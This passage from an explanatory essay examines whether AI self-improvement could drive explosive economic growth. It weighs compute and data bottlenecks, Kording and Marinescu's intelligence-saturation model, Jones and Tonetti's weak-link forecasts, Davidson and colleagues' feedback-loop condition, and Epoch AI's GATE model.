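|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Better algorithms on the same chips | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
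| The same algorithms on more chips | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Better algorithms on more chips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In this extreme case, better algorithms would have achieved nothing without more chips, though someone who saw only the first and last rows might give the algorithms much of the credit. The software-only loop therefore stops, however many brilliant researchers it has.

The real limit may be further away. If A is 10 and T is already 1,000, better algorithms can raise capability 100-fold before they reach the cap. The formula also leaves out improvements that help at every scale, some of which appeared in the experiments.

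The evidence for such a strong dependence on scale is also limited. Gundlach and colleagues used very small models and extrapolated to more than 100,000 times as much computation as their largest LSTM experiments. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and it excludes the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Past algorithms may also have depended on scale because companies kept buying more chips. Researchers had more computation every year and looked for algorithms that made good use of it. With a fixed supply, they would have looked for ways to do more with the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Gundlach and colleagues, put efficiency gains at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. Using the slower rate in the OpenAI calculation gives a return to research of only 0.35. But few people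 were trying to improve such small models, so this probably understates what a determined effort could achieve.

Growing computation may also have made discoveries easier. Eth and Davidson note that each increase in scale let researchers test algorithms that nobody could test before. On fixed chips, researchers would use up the easy discoveries sooner. Ho suspects that large improvements at a fixed scale are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already, though AI researchers might do better. He also notes that AI had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends on scale. On balance, Ho expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, but he gives a roughly 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

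### How much computation goes into experiments

AI companies use most of their research computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went into the final training of released models and the other 90% went into experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, are similar.

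OpenAI could therefore have run only about 11% more experiments if it had stopped training new products and used all its computation for experiments. The estimate also implies that OpenAI used nine times as much computation for research as for final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would not affect their elasticities if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

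Companies would hardly spend so much on experiments if a few more researchers could easily replace them. But these companies have hundreds or thousands of human researchers, and their budgets may be a poor guide to how a company with millions of AI researchers would operate. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to waste fewer experiments, since they could find bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear and study every result in depth. The savings might be large, but if half of all experiments are useless, avoiding them can at most double the number of useful ones.

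Ho and Whitfill concluded that theory and past statistics could add little more, and called for direct tests. For example, a company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computation and compare how much they discover. Researchers could also check how often an improvement from a small training run works in a large one. That check would take as much computation as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggested a much cheaper option, which is to survey research managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both.

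### Data as the limit

Most software progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the part of AI progress that growth in computation does not explain. Companies used to train language models on raw web text. Now they filter it heavily and add text that other AI models wrote for training.

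Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by comparing how much language models gained from newer designs and from newer data. The older dataset held about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newer one drew on the whole internet, and its makers had trained a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model. Better data explained most of the progress, though Patel and Han consider it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

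If AI can make the data itself, the software-only loop can continue. A model can write a million maths problems, solve them and keep the answers that pass a check, which works because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. It can also practise in simulated environments, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. This still uses chips. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports some guesses that making data takes about 20% of AI companies' computation.

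Copying from a stronger model can also save a lot of computation. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger one with about 3% of the training computation. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so this method reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities without extending them.

Other data depends on people. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that there are too few experts to design good environments quickly. To train AI to resist malicious instructions, for example, the company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the supply of such people is limited.

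Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that a lack of data would slow even AI research. Some of the necessary skills, such as running a huge computing cluster or judging which ideas are worth pursuing, exist mostly in the heads of experienced people. Reed argues that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained the job aloud, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would probably fail, and such delays could add several years to the process.

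Davidson replies that AI could learn to need less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. An AI that had learned law, video games and drug discovery from few examples would probably have a learning method that works in other fields too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but would not stop it from accelerating.

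The teenager who learns in 20 hours is proof that such learning is possible, but not that AI researchers would discover how to do it within months on existing chips. Data shortages are probably less serious for AI research than for most other work, because computers can check much of the code and the experts work at the companies developing the AI.

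## Late 2025: a fast intelligence sector joined to a slow physical one

Konrad Kording, a computer scientist and neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, both at the University of Pennsylvania, built a model of how much more the economy would produce if AI could improve itself quickly on existing chips. They published it in November 2025 in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*. Kording writes in *Intelligence saturation* that they spent a year working out why their two professions disagree. In the model, AI grows as fast as computer scientists expect, but only in work that doesn't require a body.

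### Two sectors and the workers who move between them

The intelligence sector covers everything a person could do remotely, such as programming or writing reports. The physical sector covers work that needs bodies, machines or presence. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court are physical in this sense, although they take a lot of thought. Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital:

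P = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L_P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

I = (m^(1−r)·C^r + (1 − m)^(1−r)·L_I^r)^(θ/r)

Y = (τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Physical production P comes from physical capital K, such as buildings and vehicles, and physical-sector workers L_P. Intelligence I comes from AI capital C, roughly effective compute, and intelligence-sector workers L_I. AI does a share m of the intelligence tasks. The last equation combines the two sectors into total output Y, with weight τ on the physical sector.

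The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. In the baseline, it is 0.6 (ρ = −0.67) both between physical capital and workers and between the two sectors. Intelligence tasks replace one another much more easily, with an elasticity of 2.2. The exponent θ is 0.94, so doubling all the inputs to intelligence slightly less than doubles the output.

In the model, workers move freely to whichever sector pays more until wages are equal. When AI takes over intelligence tasks, people crowd into physical jobs. The model leaves out retraining and unemployment, and all workers are equally able.

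### Why more intelligence stops helping

Kording told Penn Today that a more intelligent person might restack a table of books somewhat faster, but that hands can only move so quickly. The equations produce the same effect for a whole economy. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 between the sectors, output simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/I + 1/P)

If physical production stays at 1, raising intelligence from 1 to 10 lifts output from 1 to 2/1.1, or about 1.82. Raising it to 100 gives 2/1.01, or about 1.98, close to the ceiling of 2. Doubling intelligence from 1 to 2 adds 33% to output, but doubling it from 100 to 200 adds only 0.5%.

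With an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes

Y = (½·√I + ½·√P)²

An intelligence of 100 then gives 5.5², or about 30.

### Output and wages in the simulations

Kording and Marinescu first simulated an economy in which a fixed amount of AI, equivalent to nine times the workforce, gradually takes over the intelligence tasks. The results below come from entering their baseline values into the equations and are relative to an economy where people do all the tasks.

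| Intelligence tasks that AI does | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 71% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 93% | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| All | 100% | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| All, with unlimited AI | 100% | 18 | 7.4 |

Wages rise at first because cheap intelligence makes everyone's work more valuable, then fall because more and more people share the same buildings and machines. Doubling the physical capital raises peak wages, so the paper suggests subsidising investment in that capital.

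In further simulations, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while the amount of AI keeps growing. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then flatten. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but do not fall. But if AI capital doubles every two years and the elasticity between the sectors is 1.33 instead of 0.6, wages fall as full automation approaches and grow without limit afterwards.

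The gains can be large even though they saturate. In the baseline, output can rise 18-fold without any new buildings or machines, partly because everyone who used to do intelligence work now does physical work. The size of the gain depends heavily on τ, the weight of the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu set τ at 0.2 to produce a path where wages rise and then fall, and tested values from 0.1 to 0.35. The maximum gain falls from about 49-fold at 0.1 to about 8-fold at 0.35. Even an 8-fold gain would be an enormous change if it came within a decade or two.

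### Evidence from people, computers and chatbots

Kording and Marinescu support the idea of saturation with evidence, some of it about individuals, that extra intelligence has brought diminishing returns. Among the top 3% of earners, measured cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. A long-running study of children with IQs above 140 found that many did reasonably well but few became outstanding. Two future Nobel laureates were rejected from it because they scored too low.

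These findings are weak evidence about AI far beyond human ability. The differences between people are small, and even the cleverest person has only one body and 24 hours in a day. AI could add millions of workers that think much faster than people. Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees suggests the opposite of these findings, because a modest change in the brain had enormous effects.

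The paper also cites the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. But this decline would occur even with unlimited laboratories if the easy discoveries ran out first, so it supports diminishing returns to research without showing that physical production causes them. Kording and Marinescu mention that patents in computing and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s, an exception that matters for AI.

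Computers are a closer comparison. At its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, information and communication technology added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth, although computing power doubled about every two years. But those computers could do only a narrow range of intelligence tasks and people had to do the rest, so the bottleneck may have been human thinking rather than physical production. AI that did all the thinking would remove that bottleneck.

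The data on chatbots have a similar weakness. In some studies of particular tasks, AI raised productivity by 15–56%. But Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time, and American users reported saving 5.4% in late 2024. Averaged over the whole population, the American figure was 1.4%, which implies that only about a quarter of people used the tools. These savings depended on how good the chatbots were and how many people used them. They are weak evidence about saturation, which concerns what happens once AI does these tasks completely, because the AI of 2024 was far from doing so.

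### An elasticity borrowed from factories

Kording and Marinescu had no direct measurement of the elasticity between the two sectors, so they used 0.6, a figure from research on capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reasoned that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. But factory workers lift, weld and assemble things as well as think, so the figure partly measures how easily machines replace manual work.

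Even among values below one, the exact number matters a great deal. In the simple example with equal weights and physical production fixed at 1, unlimited intelligence gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 512 |

Körding and Marinescu tested values from 0.5 to 0.9. At the top of that range, the ceiling still exists mathematically but is too high to matter for a long time. The manufacturing figure comes from firms whose mix of workers and machines varied only moderately. It may not hold for an economy with a thousand times more intelligence, which could find new ways to save materials and machine time. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu agree that the outcome depends on this number and say somebody should measure it.

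### Physical production that AI does not improve

The other decisive assumption is that AI never makes physical production more efficient. The general model includes a term for the productivity of the physical sector, but all the simulations keep it constant. The amount of physical capital does not grow either.

The table shows output in the example with an elasticity of 0.5 when intelligence doubles every six months. Physical production either stays the same, grows by 3.4% a year, as American capital has since 1987, or grows by 30% a year.

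| Years | Physical production fixed | Growing by 3.4% a year | Growing by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 380 |

Output jumps in all three cases during the first two years. After that, it grows only as fast as physical production. The model therefore cannot be used to predict whether AI will lead to explosive growth without an assumption about how fast physical production can grow, and AI might affect that too.

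Even a small gain in physical efficiency from each doubling of intelligence would be enough for fast growth. If each doubling made physical production 7% more efficient, through better machines, factory layouts or materials, two doublings a year would eventually make output grow by over 14% a year, even with an elasticity of 0.5. The historical effect appears weaker. American productivity grew by about 1.3% a year after 1949, while computing power doubled roughly every two years. Even if computers caused all of that growth, each doubling would account for only 2.6%, and two doublings a year would yield about 5%. AI's effect could be larger, however, because those computers did not design factories by themselves.

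Readers of both popular versions of the argument raised this problem. One, commenting on the Transformer article, pointed out that intelligence could design robots and the factories that make them. Another, responding to Kording, argued that poor intelligence limits today's robots more than poor hardware does. If so, better AI would speed up the physical sector too.

The paper partly anticipates this objection. Robots have become cheaper far more slowly than AI, and if they did replace people on a large scale, one could rename the sectors the "machine domain" and the "human domain". The equations would still work, but the machine domain would include robots, which nobody can double every six months, and the human domain might be very small. The economy's growth rate would then depend on how fast machines could build more machines, which the model leaves out.

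### Jones and the weak links

Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* makes a related argument without dividing the economy into thinking and physical work. It treats production as a chain of tasks in which any one failure can ruin the result, as when a faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. The remaining weak links may be physical, but they can also be decisions, negotiations or anything else that machines do badly.

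Jones takes both fast and slow growth seriously. Jones's slides from February 2026 describe billions of virtual research assistants inventing better chips and robots, which then automate physical work. They also include a "business as usual" scenario in which growth stays at 2% a year, as it did through the arrival of electricity, engines and the internet. Perhaps those inventions only kept growth from slowing down, and AI will do the same. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, emphasizes the slower part of the argument, that AI will probably have a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

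Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for how much weak links limit the gains. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula holds for σ below one. The automated tasks then stop limiting output, and the remaining tasks, whose share is 1 − s, determine how far output can rise.

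| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, one-third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Infinitely good software would raise output by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making that work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% (they write 18%).

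Kording and Marinescu's baseline implies an 18-fold gain instead, although both models have bottlenecks. Their baseline starts with intelligence accounting for about three-quarters of income and sets σ to 0.6. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives an eightfold gain with these values. The rest comes from workers who move into physical jobs, whereas Jones and Tonetti's calculation leaves replaced workers idle. If the people and equipment from cognitive work were equally productive in the remaining tasks, that calculation would give a gain of about 78% instead of 19%.

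Their σ of 0.3 comes from the same kind of research on capital and labour as Kording and Marinescu's 0.6. An analysis of many studies found an average of 0.3, while more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti consider such estimates an upper limit for σ, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

Their other evidence is that computers' share of business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one would produce this. But the share had risen in the late 1990s, and Nordhaus found that computers' share of consumer spending grew between 2000 and 2010. AI that can do many more kinds of work might reverse the trend again.

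### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

Jones and Tonetti let AI improve physical production. In their model, new ideas make machines better at every task machines do, and automation speeds up both the search for ideas and the production of goods. To calibrate the model, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated at different dates. For American business as a whole, the estimated automated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

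They then calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines that keep getting better at the same tasks soon run into weak links, so most growth came from using them for more tasks.

Jones and Tonetti compare a future economy where automation continues as before with one where machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

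| | Automation as before | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines, compared with people | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Growth in income per person | 2% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slower case, growth over the next 75 years is nearly the same whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, but falls back towards 0.5% a year if 3% still need people. The fall is another instance of Baumol's cost disease.

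In the intermediate case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then explodes only if the feedback loop between research and output is strong enough. In the long run, 1% more research effort yields about a third of a percent more ideas. If automation continues as before, 1% more ideas raises output by almost 3%. Multiplying the two gives 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. If machines improve as they do in the computer industry, the product is 2.06 and growth explodes. Even then, weak links delay the explosion for about 40 years.

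A value of 0.95 is too close to the threshold to rule out an explosion. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, after a very long transition. The value also depends on ChatGPT's estimate that machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. According to Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, a rate of 2% would raise the value to 1.12, above the threshold, while half the estimated rate would lower it to 0.57. The model's long-run outcome therefore depends on a rate that nobody has measured well. The slow start is less sensitive to that rate because it comes mainly from the low σ.

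The results have also changed between versions. In February 2026, Markus' Academy reported that automation explained around half of past growth, while the late March version put the share at 87%. The abstract reproduced in February in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put output 19% higher by 2060, instead of 13%. In July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) described a later version with a σ of 0.2, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fast case. The paper describes its numbers as preliminary.

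Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then. The blog argues that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that σ stops mattering once no weak link needs human labour. Jones and Tonetti's model supports part of this argument, because growth explodes in it if machines can do every task. But energy or materials could still be weak links, as the blog accepts, and a low σ would make a shortage of either more damaging. The forecast for robots relies mainly on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks, which the blog assumes will carry over to physical ones.

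Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep some jobs, such as caring for dementia patients, rewiring renovated buildings and teaching kindergarten. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. An economy could build many more factories without better kindergartens, but GDP also counts care and education. If people spend most of their money on these services, slow progress in them would hold down measured GDP growth.

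### What each profession forecasts

Kording and Marinescu present their model as a way to settle a dispute between economists and AI experts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of growth forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence while most economists do not. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, puts more weight on bottlenecks, which economists take much more seriously than AI optimists do.

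The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is the best available test, because economists and AI experts answered the same questions. It also included 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Economists and employees of AI companies had the same median growth forecast, 2.5% a year. Even in the scenario with very rapid AI progress, the economists' median of 3.5% was close to the roughly 4% that experts as a whole expected by 2050.

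The experts disagreed far more within each group than between groups, especially about the rapid scenario. Economists and AI researchers expected similar AI progress, which counts against the explanation based on general intelligence. Coey's focus on economic effects fits better, but economists disagree with each other about those effects as much as they disagree with AI researchers.

Medians can hide a minority who expect explosive growth, and the AI experts included policy researchers as well as people who build the systems. Both groups may also have changed their minds since the survey. Even so, the typical AI expert's forecast was much closer to the typical economist's than to the results of the models with explosive growth.

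In the rapid scenario, experts expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline, or 10 million jobs. Their growth forecast for that scenario is far below the growth in Jones and Tonetti's faster case, where income per person is already growing nearly 10% a year in 2040.

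## Early 2026: feedback loops that run through chips, research and output

In Kording and Marinescu's model, the economy levels off because its stock of buildings and machines never grows. Real economies invest part of what they produce, so a richer economy can build more machines. In April 2026, Tom Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a model that combines this investment with AI's self-improvement. The model connects four sectors: software research, chip research, research in the rest of the economy, and the production of goods and services. Better software and chips speed up research in every sector, and higher output pays for more chips. A shortage of chips or factories would still slow this loop, but growth in them also drives it.

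### Software research and chip research

Start with software research on a fixed stock of chips. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI does, and let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. One round of feedback has three steps:

1. If software gets 1% better, the same chips do the work of 1% more AI researchers.
2. AI does a share f of the tasks, so total research effort rises by f percent.
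3. In the long run, 1% more research effort raises the level of a technology by 1/β percent, so software gets another f/β percent better.

If f/β is above 1, each round adds more than the last and growth explodes, while below 1 the rounds die out. For software, β is about 1, so even full automation only raises f/β to about 1, the threshold for explosive growth.

Now add chip research. If chips do 1% more computation per dollar, the same spending runs 1% more AI researchers. More AI researchers now improve both software and chips, so the two effects add up:

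f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H

If AI does 60% of software research and 10% of chip research, and β for chips is 0.2, based on Bloom and colleagues' data, then software contributes 0.6 and chips contribute 0.5. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can because their sum is 1.1. The combined loop takes longer than the software-only loop because better software runs on every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only after manufacturers make the new chips.

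### Output that pays for more chips

AI workers also help to produce goods and services. The extra output can pay for more chips, which run more AI workers. Let f_A be AI's share of general research, f_Y the share of workers' tasks in production that AI takes over, and ℓ labour's share of income. Growth explodes if

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(ℓ·β_A) + f_Y > 1

The total to compare with 1 is the automated share of production plus, for each kind of research, its automated share divided by its β.

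The term for general research includes ℓ because people reinvest part of the extra output, as in Aghion and colleagues' condition. With ℓ at two-thirds, this reinvestment makes the final gain 1.5 times the initial one. In production, it cancels out the effect of AI initially taking over only the workers' part.

The next table uses a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general research.

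| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Total | Share at which growth explodes |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | 100% |
| Chip research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6f | 17% |
| General research only | 0.48f | never |
| Production only | f | 100% |
| All four sectors | 7.5f | 13% |

Two-thirds of the total in the last row comes from chip research. If people kept doing all chip research, AI would have to do 40% of the tasks everywhere else. A task in chip research therefore counts five times as much as a task in production. (World Commerce Review, in a column by the four economists, puts it at about ten times, which does not match these values.)

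The 13% threshold also depends on how one measures chips. If a chip is measured by the square root of its transistor count, β doubles to 0.4 and the threshold rises to 20% everywhere, or 40% in chip research alone.

A task counts as automated only if AI can do it in place of a person. By that standard, AI may not have passed 13% even at the companies that develop it. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of self-improvement research on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that at Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of code changes involve little human interaction.

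Automation raises growth well before it reaches the threshold. World Commerce Review reports that 8% automation in every sector would double long-run growth. At 8%, the feedback loops total 0.6, so an initial gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.6, then 0.36 and so on, adding up to 2.5. At 12%, the loops total 0.9 and the same initial gain adds up to about 10.

### A singularity within six years

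Davidson and colleagues also simulated an economy where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors. When they set the simulation to match recent trends in AI progress, output became infinite within six years.

The condition helps to explain this result. Software research contributes 1, chip research 0.25, general research 0.02 and production 0.05, for a total of 1.32. Software research alone would put the economy at the threshold of 1, and most of the remaining 0.32 comes from automating 5% of chip research tasks.

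If β for software were 1.5, the total would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity. That β corresponds to a return to research of 0.67, within the range of 0.5 to 2 that Eth and Davidson considered plausible. World Commerce Review calls the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns that an economy only slightly above the threshold may take many decades to reach infinite output.

### AI that designs chips

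AI already does some chip research. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an industry overview on Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that AI is cutting the time to design a chip from 18–24 months to less than a year. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took about nine months to get Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, ready for manufacture. The industry spends over $80 billion a year on chip designers, and about 53% of semiconductor companies have trouble finding engineers who know the most advanced design software.

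Architect Labs, a start-up, went further with an AI accelerator called Redwood. Two people wrote the specification, and AI produced and checked the whole design in under two weeks, according to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng. AI models running on Redwood then found improvements to Redwood itself, a small version of the loop in the model. The company projects 3.4 times the performance per watt of an Nvidia chip, but it bases this figure on a version of Redwood running on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for testing. The Nvidia chip is also one made for small devices, not one used to train leading models.

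Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a company whose business is the whole feedback loop. The company trained its own language model to power a chip design platform, and wants to improve hardware, software and models together. The team behind AlphaChip, a Google system for arranging the parts of a chip, founded the company, and investors have valued it at $4 billion.

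The gains on advanced chips are smaller so far. OpenAI reports improvements of up to about 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area, according to 虎嗅网. Computation per dollar has been growing by roughly 27.5% a year, so even if the full 14% carried over to computation per dollar, it would equal about half a year of progress at that rate.

These examples also automate only one part of chip research. The β of 0.2 comes from the growth in transistors per chip, which depended mainly on making transistors smaller. That took new materials, new manufacturing machines and many experiments in factories. An AI that lays out circuits in two weeks does not do this work, so progress in circuit design may be a poor measure of how close chip research is to 20% automation. Access to data could also be an obstacle, since chip companies hold most real designs and have little reason to share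 them.

### Forethought's odds for three loops

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) had already estimated how likely each loop is to accelerate once AI does all the work in it, leaving aside regulation and other human decisions to slow it down.

| Loop | Estimated return | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes better software | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | 50% |
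| AI also designs better chips | about 4 for chips | 65% for chips alone, 75% with software |
| AI and robots also build the chips | above 1 for production | 80% for production alone, 90% with the other two |

The estimate for chips starts from a historical return of about 5. Human thinking may account for only 60% of the inputs to chip research, which lowers the return to 3. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI, which might double the return to 6. Forethought then lowers it to 4 because the easiest improvements will run out. A return of 4 would be far above the threshold, so a probability of only 65% implies a lot of doubt about the estimate. One reason for doubt is that some experts think today's chip technology is approaching physical limits.

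The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so the return is about 1 even without new ideas. Any improvement in the robots raises it above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but in the past better technology has more than made up for scarcity.

Forethought adds the loops' returns together, as in the condition above for when AI does everything. Software with a return of 0.7 and chips with a return of 0.5 would therefore accelerate together, although neither would alone. If the three loops were independent, there would be a 96.5% chance that at least one would accelerate. Forethought's estimate of 90% is lower because the loops could fail for the same reason, for instance if greater intelligence did not help much with research.

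These are probabilities that progress speeds up, which it can do while still being slow. If the number of robots doubled in ten years, then in nine, then in eight, that would count as acceleration. The loop most likely to accelerate is also the most physical one, and it is probably the slowest.

### How fast automation has to spread

The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which leaves out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode with an elasticity below 1 if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

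Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and let f again be the share of tasks that AI does. For each extra percent of AI labour to keep adding the same percentage to research, f/(1 − f) has to grow (1 − σ) times as fast as AI labour per human worker. The table assumes that σ is 0.5 and that the number of people stays constant. It starts with AI doing 20% of the tasks, with as much labour on each task as people put into each of theirs.

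| AI labour, compared with the start | Gain in research effort from 1% more AI labour, if AI still does 20% of tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep the gain at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 33% |
| 16 | 0.015% | 50% |
| 64 | 0.004% | 67% |
| 256 | 0.001% | 80% |

Without further automation, the feedback almost disappears by the time AI labour has grown 16-fold. If AI labour doubled every seven months, as the world's stock of AI computation has since 2022, preventing this would require AI's share of tasks to rise from 20% to 50% in 28 months and to 80% in another 28. Jones and Tonetti estimated that, in the past, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, the rise from 20% to 50% alone would take 27 years.

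Much of the disagreement between the two models is about the speed of automation. Both allow for an explosion and include bottlenecks in some form, but Jones and Tonetti carry forward the past speed, while Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen if it were much higher. In an explosion, AI labour grows faster and faster, so AI would also have to take over tasks faster and faster until it did practically all of them. Some of the last tasks would probably be physical, such as repairing machines in a chip factory.

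### Automation that produces its own data

Davidson and colleagues take the automated shares as given in their condition. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) let the speed of automation depend on data. When people or machines do a task, they produce data about it, such as recordings of phone calls or a law firm's past cases. Companies use the data to train AI, which gets better at tasks it already does and becomes cheap enough to take over new ones, including those of the people who produced the data.

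Farboodi and colleagues first hold capital fixed, which they compare to a period when supply chains prevent companies from adding computing power quickly. Automation may start fast, but it then becomes very slow. If tasks are complements, the share that people still do falls in proportion to

t^(−η/(1 − η))

where t is time and η is the percentage by which 1% more data improves AI at a task. With an η of 0.2, as in one of their simulations, the exponent is −¼. Halving the remaining share then takes 15 times as long as everything that came before. If it has taken five years to get down to 10% of tasks, getting down to 5% takes until year 80. AI could do these tasks, but people do them more cheaply because there is too little data and computing power to go round.

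If people can invest in more capital, however, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if tasks are complements, extra data helps less and less, and machines wear out. In a simplified version of the model, output is A·K, where K is capital and A is its productivity. More capital means more output, which generates more data, which raises A and makes the next round of investment more productive. Neither data nor capital alone would cause this explosive growth.

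Ignoring wear, if A rises in proportion to Y^ω, where Y is output, the growth rate does too. This is the earlier equation for self-improving software with b equal to −ω. But a singularity in the equations can be a long way off. With an ω of 0.2, output would become infinite after about 167 years if growth started at 3% a year, and after 50 years if it started at 10%.

To prove the result, Farboodi and colleagues assume that all tasks are equally easy to automate and that investment turns into capital without delay. The second assumption matters most for chips and factories. The paper also suggests that automation may spread unevenly. If data from software work mostly improves AI at software work, that sector becomes so productive that it attracts the available capital, which can delay the start of automation elsewhere.

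### GATE: expensive chips and very fast growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes some of the physical frictions that the other models leave out. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. A planner chooses how much to invest to make people as well off as possible over time.

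Companies can expand the stock of chips quickly only at a much higher price. Factories need specialised machines and materials, and building one usually takes 1.6 to 2.2 years. With the default settings in the documentation by Epoch AI, the average cost of new computing capacity rises as follows:

| Capacity added per year, compared with the existing stock | Cost, compared with the normal price |
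|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

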